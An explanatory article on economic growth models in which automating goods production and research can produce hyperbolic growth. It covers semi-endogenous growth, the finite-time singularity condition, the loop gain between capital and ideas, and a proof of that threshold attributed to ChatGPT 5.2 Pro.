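# Hyperbolic growth in multi-sector models of technological progress with automation

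## How growth models represent production, research and automation

In hyperbolic growth, a quantity's growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so steeply that the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Some fairly standard economic models produce this once machines do enough of the work of making goods and, above all, research. Economists don't take the infinity literally. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) point out that physics rules it out. They see the relevant possibility as an economy that follows something like the explosive path for a while, until land, energy or some other limit slows it.

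Machines that do research would not necessarily make growth rates rise for ever. Better machines speed up research, but each discovery may also make the next one harder to find, and then the machines have to keep improving just to hold progress at its old pace. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote and disagree with a 1965 passage by the statistician I. J. Good, who argued that because "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

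Which effect is larger depends on an exponent. Suppose the level of technology is A and new technology arrives at the rate A^m per year. With m = 0.5, doubling A raises the yearly addition by 41 percent, but the stock is now twice as large, so the percentage growth rate falls by 29 percent. With m = 1.5, doubling A raises the yearly addition by 183 percent and the growth rate by 41 percent. The growth rate stays the same only when m = 1. Economists call m an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in another, with everything else unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues state the general rule in terms of this elasticity and let it change as technology advances, so an acceleration can begin and later end. If m stays constant above one, technology reaches infinity at a finite date. Much of the difference between models is in what determines m.

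### Output and capital

A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, like the machines in a country or the designs its engineers know. A flow is an amount per year, like output or saving. For a stock K, dK/dt is the yearly change, and the growth rate is that change divided by K.

The usual production function is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output per year, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is again technology. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. The exponent α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, and it has a second meaning too. If competition makes firms pay for each input what its last unit adds to output, the owners of capital receive the share α of all income and workers receive 1−α. Trammell and Korinek put capital's share in the developed world at about one third, roughly constant over time, so α = 1/3 is a natural starting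 value.

The exponents on capital and labour add up to one because doubling every physical input doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) explains this with a thought experiment in which output is doubled by building a second, identical factory on identical land, with identical machines and workers. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent when α = 1/3, since the same workers are spread over twice as many machines.

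Capital itself changes according to

dK/dt = sY − δK

where s is the fraction of output that people save and invest, and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Take 100 workers, 800 units of capital and A = 1. Output is 200. With a saving rate of 25 percent the economy adds 50 units of capital, and with 5 percent depreciation it loses 40. Capital rises to 810, or by 1.25 percent, but output rises by only 0.4 percent. So saving grows more slowly than the wear it has to make good. When capital gets to about 1,118 units, saving only just replaces what wears out, and growth stops.

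Better technology keeps growth going. Suppose A grows at the rate g_A while labour stays constant. Output rises directly, and some of the extra output is invested in capital, which raises output again. Eventually capital and output grow at the same rate g, which is called a balanced growth path. Then g = g_A + αg, which gives g = g_A/(1−α). With technological progress of 1 percent a year, output grows by 1.5 percent a year when α is one third and by 10 percent when α is 0.9. This is already a feedback loop, and α measures its strength. Automation raises α, which is one reason it matters so much in these models.

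### Ideas

The production function doesn't explain where A comes from. In the models, A is a stock of ideas, such as designs, methods and programs. Unlike machines, ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use them at once. In Jones's example, a million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write their spreadsheet program only once. In the factory example, the second factory can use the first one's blueprints, so doubling capital and labour is enough to double output, and doubling A as well quadruples it. Ideas and physical inputs together therefore have increasing returns to scale.

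New ideas come from the ideas production function

dA/dt = R^λ A^(1−β)

where R is research input, for the moment simply the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how well research runs in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much; at λ = 0.5 they find only 41 percent more, because they duplicate one another's work. To see what β does, divide both sides by A. The growth rate of technology is then R^λ A^(−β), so with β above zero every further percent of improvement takes more research than the last one did. For β between zero and one, old discoveries still help researchers add more technology per year than before, though less than in proportion. Above one, even the yearly additions shrink unless research grows. (Many papers write φ for 1−β. With a fixed number of researchers, 1−β is also the m of the opening example.)

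The leading models of around 1990, among them Paul Romer's, set β to zero, which makes growth proportional to the number of researchers. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, points out that because population grows exponentially, the growth rate of income per person should have grown exponentially too, but in the twentieth century it did not. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, had already proposed a fix that amounts to letting β be greater than zero, and most of the later literature on explosive growth builds on it.

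The main result takes two lines. For R^λ A^(−β) to stay constant, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. In growth rates:

g_A = (λ/β) g_R = r g_R

Technology grows at a constant rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing, and its growth rate is then the growth rate of researchers multiplied by the ratio r, the returns to research. The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, so population growth determines how fast technology grows in the long run. With λ = 1, β = 3 and a population that grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows by a third of a percent a year. If the number of researchers stays fixed, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate keeps falling. With β = 1 and a starting rate of 2 percent a year, growth falls to 1 percent after 50 years and to half a percent after 150. Economists call this model semi-endogenous because research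 inside the model produces the ideas, but a constant growth rate requires population growth, which comes from outside it.

A country that saves more, or moves more people into research, therefore ends up richer but does not grow permanently faster. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a model with capital, but also finds that innovation can swing up and down instead of settling if a large stock of knowledge makes new ideas hard enough to find.

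Jones's 2022 review discusses evidence from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that β is above zero. The clearest case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2010. Research effort behind it grew 18-fold over the period. If λ is one and β were zero, the growth rate should have risen 18-fold too, but it stayed near 35 percent a year. Some twenty doublings multiply the transistor count by about a million, and a million to the power 0.2 is roughly 16, so a β of about 0.2 would offset the increase in research effort. The same method gives a β of about 3 for the US economy as a whole and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. Growth data of this kind determine only the ratio of λ to β, so a smaller λ would shrink all these estimates in proportion but leave them above zero.

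Jones attributes only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to more schooling, a better allocation of talent and resources, and a rising share of people in research. None of these other changes can continue indefinitely, so they cannot sustain growth in the long run.

Economists have looked for ways to avoid needing ever more researchers. One is to make researchers more productive, but Jones doubts this would work, because if a year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, twenty years of it raise productivity only once, by a fixed multiple. Other models let the number of products grow with the population, so that research effort per product stays constant and income can grow even if the population doesn't. In the 1998 paper, Jones objects that this works only if the number of products grows at exactly the same rate as the population.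 That seems a fair complaint, although semi-endogenous growth also rests on a special assumption, that the population keeps growing exponentially. A third option is to use machines, which are an accumulable input, meaning that an economy can build more of them as its output rises. If machines can do research, R no longer depends on the birth rate.

### Tasks and automation

Most of this literature represents automation with a model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, restates the model in terms of tasks. Production consists of a list of tasks. Labour does a task until it is automated, and then one unit of capital does the work of one unit of labour. Total output is the product of the outputs of all the tasks, each raised to an exponent that reflects the task's importance, and the exponents add up to one.

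Suppose there are ten tasks, each with exponent 0.1, and machines do three of them. Capital spreads evenly over three tasks and labour over seven:

Y = A (K/3)^0.3 (L/7)^0.7 ≈ 0.18 A K^0.3 L^0.7

This is the Cobb-Douglas function again, with α equal to the automated share f, which is 0.3 here. The constant 0.18 has no effect on growth. If the tasks differ in importance, f is the sum of the exponents on the automated tasks. For example, if three tasks with exponents 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 are automated, f is 0.35.

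If a fourth task is automated with the same 800 units of capital and 100 workers, output rises from about 34 to about 45, because capital is plentiful and the workers can concentrate on six tasks instead of seven. If there were less capital per automated task than labour per remaining task, automating the fourth task would lower output, and firms would have no reason to do it. Automating the task also raises the multiplier 1/(1−α) from 1.43 to 1.67, so each percent of technological progress brings more growth from then on.

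Taken at face value, this implies that two centuries of automation should have raised both the growth rate and capital's share of income, but both were fairly stable in the twentieth-century United States. Aghion and colleagues discuss an explanation from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, that people invent new tasks for labour about as fast as machines take over the old ones. Aghion and colleagues themselves drop the assumption that tasks multiply together.

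Research also consists of tasks, and Aghion and colleagues give data analysis, ordering supplies and sequencing genomes as examples. Under Zeira's assumptions, research input becomes R = K^γ S^(1−γ), where S is the number of human researchers and γ is the automated share of research tasks. If γ is above zero, higher output can fund more research without additional researchers.

### How easily one task replaces another

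A more general way to combine tasks X₁ to Xₙ, with weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to one, is

Y = A [w₁X₁^((θ−1)/θ) + … + wₙXₙ^((θ−1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ−1))

The new parameter θ is the elasticity of substitution. If the price of one task falls by 1 percent relative to another, buyers use θ percent more of it relative to the other.

This example uses two tasks of equal weight, with 100 units of the first, 1 unit of the second, and A = 1. When θ is below one, the tasks are complements. At θ = 0.5, output is just under 2, and even an infinite amount of the first task would raise it only to 2. Trammell and Korinek give the example of food, which took a smaller share of people's spending as it became plentiful. At θ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Output is 10 and grows without limit as the first task does, while each task keeps a fixed share of spending. When θ is above one, the tasks are substitutes.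 At θ = 2, output is about 30, and it would still be 25 without the second task. Factory-made goods are substitutes for handmade ones in this sense, and they took a growing share of spending as they became abundant.

Substitution happens at two levels, within tasks and between them. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models machines and workers as perfect substitutes within any one task, apart from differences in productivity, so firms use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, θ, is below one, so extra bookkeeping does little to make up for a shortage of plumbing. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a later version of their survey, takes the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole to be no greater than one today, though advanced AI might raise it.

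### Sectors

In models of explosive growth, a sector is an activity with its own production function. Goods production turns capital and labour into output. Software research improves programs, including AI algorithms, so that the same chips can do more. Hardware research improves the chips. General technology research covers the other ideas that raise productivity in the wider economy. Each research sector has its own level of technology, λ, β and automated share f. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects such sectors in a network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive.

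Cunningham and colleagues measure the technology level of the AI software sector as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. By one simple version of this measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year.

Lumping the sectors together would hide large differences in their returns to research, r. With λ = 1, the estimates Jones reports put r at about 5 for chip density and about one third for the US economy as a whole. This means that a permanent 1 percent increase in research eventually raises the number of transistors per chip by about 5 percent and productivity in the whole economy by about a third of a percent.

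## When a self-reinforcing quantity reaches infinity in finite time

One equation is enough to show how a quantity that feeds its own growth can become infinite at a finite date:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the level of technology, k is a positive constant, and p is the elasticity called m in the earlier doubling examples, here assumed to be the same at every level of A. The growth rate is kA^(p−1), which rises with A only if p is above one. A rising growth rate does not always take A to infinity at a finite date, so we need the full solution to tell whether it does here.

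### The power-law equation

The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow A^(1−p) instead of A, because A^(1−p) changes by the same amount, (1−p)k, every year. If A starts at A0 and p is not one, this gives

A(t) = [A0^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

At p = 1 the solution is the exponential A0 e^(kt).

Suppose k = 0.02 and A0 = 1, so that growth starts at 2 percent a year whatever p is. With p = 0.5, the solution is A = (1 + 0.01t)². After a century, technology has quadrupled, but its growth rate has halved to 1 percent. With p = 1, growth stays at 2 percent, and technology is 7.4 times its starting level after a century. With p = 1.5, 1/√A starts at 1 and falls by 0.01 every year, so after 100 years it reaches zero and A is infinite. Growth rises from 2 percent at the start to 4 percent after 50 years, 20 percent after 90 and 200 percent after 99. A is only 4 after 50 years and 100 after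 90.

At p = 1.5, infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years because each takes 29 percent less time than the one before. The first takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. At p = 1, every doubling takes 35 years, so the quantity never reaches infinity. At p = 0.5, the first doubling takes 41 years and each later one takes 41 percent longer than the one before.

For any p above one, the date of the singularity is

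t* = 1/((p−1) k A0^(p−1))

The term kA0^(p−1) is technology's initial growth rate, so the date of the singularity depends only on that rate and how far p lies above one. If growth starts at 2 percent a year, the singularity is 50 years away with p = 2, 500 years with p = 1.1 and 5,000 years with p = 1.01.

The growth economist Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, used this sensitivity against models popular at the time, in which output was proportional to capital in a broad sense that could include skills and knowledge. Such models produce steady growth only if p is exactly one, and Solow compared relying on exactly constant returns to believing in the tooth fairy. Solow let output be K^(1+h) with h = 0.05, so that 20 percent more capital raises output by slightly more than 21 percent, which might be hard to distinguish from strict proportionality in data. If people invest 10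 percent of output and the capital stock is worth one year's output, output becomes infinite in about 200 years. One year's output is a low figure for capital. With four years' output, as in the earlier example of 800 units of capital and an output of 200, it takes 800 years. Solow's point still holds, because even with the original figures, h would have to be about 0.00001 to delay infinite output for a million years, and nobody could tell that value from zero.

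### Good's argument

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) turns I. J. Good's argument into an equation of this kind. In the model, AI improves exponentially as long as humans design it. Once AI is as intelligent as its designers, it takes over the design work, and from then on dA/dt = kA², so p is 2. Kendiukhov measures machine intelligence by processor performance, assumes that it doubles every 18 months, and puts humans 100 times ahead at the start. AI then catches up after ten years, and its intelligence reaches infinity 2.2 years later, around 2030.

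Kendiukhov offers this date as an illustration and regards it as a lower bound. A tenfold error in the initial gap would move it by only five years. The exponent p matters much more. With p = 1.1 the last stage would take 22 years instead of 2.2, and with p at or below one it would never end.

An exponent of 2 assumes that ideas don't get harder to find. With β above zero, a technology that only makes its own improvement easier slows down, as in the earlier case of a fixed number of researchers. Good had something stronger in mind, since his machines are also the researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, represents this by setting research input R in the ideas production function equal to CA, where C is computing power and A is the efficiency of the AI software. When A doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers. The equation becomes

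dA/dt = C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and with constant computing power p = 1+λ−β. This is above one only if λ is greater than β, in other words if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are greater than one.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and β = 1, and a machine designs a successor that is twice as efficient. This doubles the number of artificial researchers, which raises research output by 41 percent, but each further percent of improvement now takes twice as much research output. The growth rate therefore falls by 29 percent. The successor and every machine after it can still design a better one, and A grows without bound, but each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last. So Good's premise can hold at every step without an intelligence explosion. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the same premise gives p = 1.5, and an explosion occurs.

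In this model, the number of researchers grows while their ability stays the same, and Ord suggests calling the result a labour explosion. The model may understate what could happen, because the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

It is also unclear whether machines would face the same β as people. Aghion and colleagues discuss two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is that human researchers have to learn more and more before they can add anything. A machine that can take in far more of what is known might escape this problem. The other is that people find the easy ideas first, and better researchers would not change that.

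### The integral test

Progress need not follow a power of A at all. In the general case

dA/dt = F(A)

where F is any function that stays positive. At level A, technology rises by F(A) per year, so a small gain dA takes dA/F(A) years. The time to infinity is the sum of these waiting times over all levels from A0 upwards:

t* = ∫ dA/F(A), from A0 to infinity

If the integral converges to a finite value, A becomes infinite at the date equal to that value. If it diverges, A eventually passes every level but is finite at every date. Solow gives this test in a footnote. For F(A) = kA^p, the integral converges exactly when p is above one, and its value is the singularity date given earlier.

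Some functions rise faster than A but still fail the test. The standard example is F(A) = kA log A, with the natural logarithm and A0 above one. The growth rate is k log A, which rises without bound. To see where this leads, write u for log A. Since du/dt is the growth rate of A, the equation becomes du/dt = ku, which is ordinary exponential growth. So the logarithm of A grows exponentially, and A itself grows double-exponentially:

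A(t) = A0^(e^(kt))

This eventually becomes enormous but never infinite. If F(A) = kA(log A)² instead, the equation for u is du/dt = ku², which is the power-law equation with an exponent of 2. Therefore u and A both become infinite at t* = 1/(k log A0). This growth is explosive but not hyperbolic, because F is not a power of A.

The appendix to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists many such cases. The table below gives a selection, with constants left out.

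| F(A) | A over time | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A (log A)² | e^(1/(t*−t)) | Yes |
| A^1.5 | 1/(t*−t)² | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t*−t) | Yes |
| e^A | −log(t*−t) | Yes |

The elasticity of A log A is 1 + 1/log A. It is above one at every level of technology, but as A rises it falls towards one too quickly for a singularity. The elasticity of A(log A)² is 1 + 2/log A, which also falls towards one, but slowly enough for a singularity to occur. An elasticity above one therefore guarantees a singularity only if it stays above one by some fixed margin.

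Ord suggests that growth could follow A log A if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. Kendiukhov gets the same equation by assuming that the growth rate of AI depends on the logarithm of its designer's intelligence. Ord concedes that the range of such functions is narrow and that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push growth out of that range. He thinks growth without a singularity becomes much more likely once one allows for the time each round of improvement takes.

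### Two kinds of growth explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek adopted both terms in their survey, but in the later version they use "double-exponential" and "hyperbolic" growth instead. These terms are slightly narrower. For example, Ord describes a quantity that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continues, this is a Type I explosion, but the quantity grows only as e^(0.05t²), more slowly than a double exponential.

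A Type I explosion doesn't require machines that do research. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do every task in goods production, so output is Y = AK, and A improves at a steady rate g for reasons outside the model. If capital doesn't wear out, output grows at the rate g + sA, where s is the share of output that people invest. If A improves by 1 percent a year, s is 20 percent, and each unit of capital initially produces 0.2 units of output a year, then output grows by 5 percent a year at first, 9 percent after 70 years and 17 percent after 140. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this kind of growth with robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. Output in this economy could become infinite at a finite date only if the growth of A sped up, for example because higher output paid for more research.

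The distinction also helps with older forecasts of a "technological singularity". Aghion and colleagues read Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay as predicting a Type II explosion, and Ray Kurzweil, who expected the singularity around 2045, as predicting a Type I explosion. Other writers use "singularity" for the moment when machines become more intelligent than people, which Kendiukhov points out could happen with linear growth.

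### Physical limits and the meaning of the date

A model with a Type II explosion can be useful even though infinite output is physically impossible, and Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models expects it to occur. Exponential growth can't continue forever either, but it still describes well the early growth of many things that later level off. The important questions are how long the equation remains a good approximation and what happens when it stops being one.

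A ceiling is easy to add to the example with p = 1.5:

dA/dt = 0.02 A^1.5 (1 − A/M)

Here M is the highest level that technology can reach. For a rough idea of M, Trammell and Korinek note that sunlight brings energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. If energy use rose in proportion to A and sunlight were the only limit, M would be about 5,000. With that ceiling, progress is only 2 percent slower when A reaches 100, after roughly 90 years. Growth peaks at about 54 percent a year when A is a third of M, and then falls to zero. With M = 100, the early decades look much the same, but growth never reaches 8 percent a year.

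The height of the ceiling has little effect on timing. Without the braking term, technology would reach 5,000 times its starting level after 98.6 years and 500,000 times after 99.9 years. Raising the ceiling a hundredfold would therefore prolong the explosion by about 15 months.

Nobody knows where the limits to growth lie. Trammell and Korinek doubt that natural resources will impose a hard limit in the foreseeable future, since they receive less than 5 percent of income and their share is not noticeably rising. Aghion and colleagues point out that some technologies are much closer to their limits than others. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while the laws of thermodynamics leave power plants little room to become more efficient. Ord adds that AI might stall well below any ultimate limit because of constraints from silicon chips, neural networks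 or the available training data.

Modellers therefore treat the singularity as a sign that something outside the model must take over before that date. Kendiukhov compares it to a phase transition and mentions world population, which followed a hyperbola only until around 1970. A hyperbolic model can still be useful if it fits a long stretch of growth better than equally simple alternatives. It can show which conditions make growth accelerate and, if p is known, roughly when the acceleration becomes dramatic, but it can't predict how high technology will rise or what happens afterwards.

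Some quantities can become infinite harmlessly. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which is infinite if the system is 100 percent reliable. That is unusual but possible. The same could happen to the "time horizon" that the AI evaluator METR uses to measure how long a task an AI system can complete. An infinite time horizon on one kind of task would not make the system better than people at everything else, let alone make output infinite.

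It would also be hard to tell in advance whether growth was heading for a singularity. The hyperbolic example with p = 1.5 starts with 2 percent growth, as does the double-exponential path F(A) = 0.02 A log A (in units that make log A equal to 1 at the start). After 50 years the hyperbolic path grows by 4 percent a year and the double-exponential one by 5.4 percent. The double-exponential path never reaches infinity, yet it grows faster until about year 80, only 20 years before the hyperbolic path becomes infinite. Ord concludes more generally that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless one knows the form of F, because the integral test depends on F at all higher levels. An elasticity above one is still evidence for a singularity, but it is fairly weak.

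Random shocks make the date even less certain. Kendiukhov simulated the equation with p = 2. Without noise, growth exploded after 25 periods. With noise, it exploded after anywhere from about 25 to 200 periods, and in some runs it did not explode within the 200 periods simulated. Strong noise could also make a hyperbolic path look exponential. The size of these effects depends on the assumption that shocks grow in proportion to A², as fast as progress itself, and real shocks may well be milder. Even without noise, the date is very sensitive to p. If growth is 2 percent today and p is estimated at 1.1, give or take 0.1, the singularity could be 250 years away or never come.

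## Ideas and capital feeding each other

An economy can contain a self-reinforcing loop even if no quantity in it speeds up its own growth. Better technology raises output, people invest part of the extra output in capital, and some of the new capital does research, which improves technology again. The smallest model of this loop has two growing stocks, technology and capital:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

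dK/dt = sY − δK

dA/dt = K^γ A^(1−β)

The numbers of workers and researchers are constant. The last line omits human researchers because they would only multiply it by a constant. If research runs in parallel without loss, γ is the share of research tasks that machines do. Otherwise, γ is that share multiplied by λ.

As long as α is below one and β is above zero, neither capital nor technology can explode on its own. Capital eventually stops growing, and technology grows more and more slowly. Aghion and colleagues work through three examples in which automation connects the two.

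### Full automation of goods or research

The first example is the Type I explosion described earlier, in which machines do all the work in goods production but none in research. Technology speeds up the growth of capital, but capital doesn't contribute to technological progress, so there is no feedback loop between them.

Trammell and Korinek point out that when machines can do all the work in goods production, growth becomes hyperbolic for any positive γ, however quickly ideas get harder to find. Capital can then reproduce itself, so it grows exponentially even without new ideas. If research uses some of this capital, technology can keep growing exponentially too, and better technology makes capital grow even faster.

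The second example reverses the roles. Workers make all the goods, so Y = AL, and machines do all the research, so γ = 1. If capital grew exactly in step with technology, we could replace K by A in the research equation and get dA/dt = A^(2−β), which explodes when β is below one. But capital falls behind, because it takes time to build up. To deal with this, Aghion and colleagues look at the two growth rates. Without depreciation, and in units that make sL equal to one, these are

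g_A = K/A^β and g_K = A/K

Their product is A^(1−β), which no longer contains capital. Technology must also eventually grow faster than capital. If the two grew at the same rate, A/K would be constant and so would the growth rate of capital, but technology's growth rate would keep rising, which is a contradiction. So the square of g_A is larger than the product of the two rates, and

g_A > A^((1−β)/2)

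When β is below one, the growth rate therefore rises at least as fast as a positive power of A, and technology still becomes infinite at a finite date, although capital's delay slows its growth. With β = 0.5, the guaranteed power is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if capital kept up.

### Partial automation and loop gain

The third example is the most surprising because growth can explode even though people still do some of the work in both sectors. We can see when this happens by tracing the effects of a small improvement in technology once around the loop between ideas and capital.

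If technology becomes 1 percent better and stays that way, the multiplier in goods production eventually leaves capital 1/(1−α) percent higher. If capital is permanently 1 percent higher, technology ends up γ/β percent above the path it would otherwise have followed, because γ now plays the part that λ had in the returns to research, λ/β. Multiplying the two effects gives the loop gain:

loop gain = γ/((1−α)β)

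If it is above one, each trip around the loop returns a larger improvement than the one that started it, and growth explodes. Aghion and colleagues give the case in which α, β and γ are all one half. An improvement of 1 percent in technology then leads to 2 percent more capital, which leads to a further 2 percent improvement in technology. The loop gain is 2, and the economy reaches a singularity although people still do half of the tasks in goods production and half of those in research. (Aghion and colleagues write γ for the loop gain itself and β for the exponent on capital in research.)

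Trammell and Korinek derive the same condition by starting with capital. If capital grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows by γ/β percent and output by γ/β + α percent. When γ/β + α is above one, which is equivalent to a loop gain above one, output grows faster than capital. Because investment is a share of output, capital growth then speeds up too.

All this assumes that tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, with θ equal to one. If tasks are complements, Aghion and colleagues find that growth can explode only once machines do every task.

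### The proof

Following one small improvement around the loop doesn't prove that anything becomes infinite at a finite date. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, published a short proof by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. Like the earlier solution of the power-law equation, it follows powers of the growing quantities. Here the useful powers are

k = K^(1−α) and a = A^β

Leaving depreciation aside for the moment, the two equations become

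dk/dt = c₁A and da/dt = c₂K^γ

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Capital no longer appears in its own equation, and neither does technology, so the diminishing returns have disappeared from view. They come back when we write A and K in terms of a and k:

dk/dt = c₁ a^n, with n = 1/β

da/dt = c₂ k^m, with m = γ/(1−α)

Each quantity now feeds only the other one, and the product mn is the loop gain.

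The next step is to get rid of k. ChatGPT's proof does this by differentiating the second equation again, but there is a quicker way to the same result. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

k^m dk = (c₁/c₂) a^n da

Integrating both sides shows that k^(m+1) is a multiple of a^(n+1) plus a constant. Once both quantities are large, the constant hardly matters, so k is roughly proportional to a^((n+1)/(m+1)). Putting this into the equation for a leaves a single power-law equation:

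da/dt ≈ C a^q, with q = (mn + m)/(m + 1)

The exponent q is above one exactly when the loop gain mn is above one. In that case, by the integral test, a becomes infinite at a finite date, and so do technology, capital and output. If mn equals one, q is also one and growth is exponential. If mn is below one and there is no depreciation, technology and capital still grow forever, but only as powers of time, so their growth rates fall towards zero.

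In the exactly balanced case, saving more raises the growth rate permanently, which it does not do in semi-endogenous growth. For example, with α = γ = 0.5, β = 1 and no depreciation, doubling the saving rate raises the long-run growth rate by 41 percent. This result requires the exponents to balance exactly, the kind of coincidence Solow objected to.

### Why depreciation does not move the threshold

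During an explosion, capital's growth rate rises without bound, so losing 5 percent of the capital stock a year to wear eventually makes no difference. Jones's note treats depreciation briefly, with a similar argument. But depreciation matters more at the start, when growth is slow, and it might prevent the explosion from starting.

It can't. Suppose that technology improves so slowly that capital always has time to settle at the level where investment only just replaces wear. This level is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting it into the research equation gives

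dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β+γ/(1−α))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent is above one when γ/(1−α) is greater than β, which is again the condition that the loop gain exceeds one. So progress accelerates even while depreciation holds capital back, and it keeps accelerating until depreciation no longer matters. If the loop gain is one or less, there is no singularity without depreciation, and losing some capital every year certainly won't create one.

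Trammell and Korinek derive the threshold quickly with nearly the same calculation, by assuming that capital stays proportional to output. This gives the right threshold but can give a misleading date for the singularity. When α, β and γ are all one half, the calculation gives an exponent of 1.5. Near the singularity, however, output grows faster than capital, and technology grows as if the exponent were only 1.25. If technology is growing by 2 percent a year, the singularity is 100 years away with an exponent of 1.5 and 200 years away with an exponent of 1.25.

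### The history of the proof

The condition was in print for several years before its original authors published a correct derivation. In their 2019 chapter, Aghion and colleagues tried to extend the argument from the fully automated research example. They multiplied the two growth rates, worked out the case in which technology grows faster than capital, and stated that the other cases follow the same logic. Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the survey, found an error and wrote a correct proof. In an annotated copy of the chapter, Charles Jones now marks the last step of the original derivation as wrong.

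The paper works out a different case from the one in its own illustration, where α, β and γ are all one half and capital ends up growing one and a half times as fast as technology.

Trammell's proof was longer than Jones had hoped. Jones was pleased that the problem was not trivial, but suspected that a cleaner argument existed and began using the problem to test AI models. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced the argument above in a conversation on 13 December 2025, and Jones published it on 2 January 2026, naming the model as the author. The prompt already defined the loop gain, though not by that name, and stated that a singularity occurs when it is above one, so ChatGPT only had to find a proof. ChatGPT also came up with the name "loop gain".

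Jones then asked how anyone could have known to use these particular powers of K and A. They can be found by recognizing that each equation is a Bernoulli equation if the other stock is taken as given. In a Bernoulli equation, a quantity's growth depends on a power of the quantity itself, and the right change of variable removes that power. The same method works for other growth models built from Cobb-Douglas functions.

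### How far current values are from the threshold

Now take values closer to those of a present-day economy. Let the labour share 1−α be 0.6, let β be 3.1, in line with the economy-wide estimates mentioned earlier, and suppose that γ is 0.1. The loop gain is

0.1/(0.6 × 3.1) ≈ 0.05

A 1 percent improvement in technology therefore leads to a further improvement of only about 0.05 percent, and the next round adds about 0.003 percent. Together, these and all later rounds add less than 6 percent to the original improvement.

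With these numbers, even automating research completely would not cause an explosion, because raising γ to one raises the loop gain only to 0.54. Machines would also have to take over enough of goods production to bring the labour share below about 0.32.

Automating goods production almost completely would not be enough by itself either. If machines replace all labour but land and other natural resources keep a 5 percent share of income, α is 0.95 and, with γ still at 0.1, the loop gain is 0.65. Trammell and Korinek conclude that a resource share this large would not prevent hyperbolic growth as long as capital has a "non-negligible" share in research. With β = 3.1, capital's share in research would have to be above about 0.16.

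A loop gain below one can still raise growth substantially, because the loop amplifies growth that comes from elsewhere. If the loop gain is G, successive rounds of feedback multiply that growth by 1 + G + G² + …, which equals 1/(1−G). Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which β is 3, people make the goods and the population grows. When people also do the research, technology grows at a third of the rate of population growth. When machines do the research, the loop gain is one third and technology grows at half the rate of population growth. The loop permanently raises technology's growth rate by 50 percent without making growth explosive.

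### Coupled variables in an earlier model

The idea that two stocks can become infinite together is older than the literature on AI and growth. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, studied a model in which neither capital nor technology would become infinite alone. They looked for solutions in which both stocks are powers of 1/(t*−t), where t* is the date of the singularity, and found that such a solution exists when γ is greater than β.

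Suppose that α is one third, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.75, and that capital doesn't wear out. If capital were fixed, technology would grow only like t². If technology were fixed, capital would grow like t^1.5. When each speeds up the other's growth, technology grows like 1/(t*−t)^8.5 and capital like 1/(t*−t)^7, so both become infinite at the same date, t*.

Their condition, γ > β, lacks the α in the one above because technology in their model makes only labour more productive, so Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α). A 1 percent improvement in technology then raises output by 1−α percent instead of 1 percent, which exactly cancels the multiplier 1/(1−α) and leaves a loop gain of γ/β. An estimate of β must be adjusted before it is used with the other production function, because the two functions measure technology in different units.

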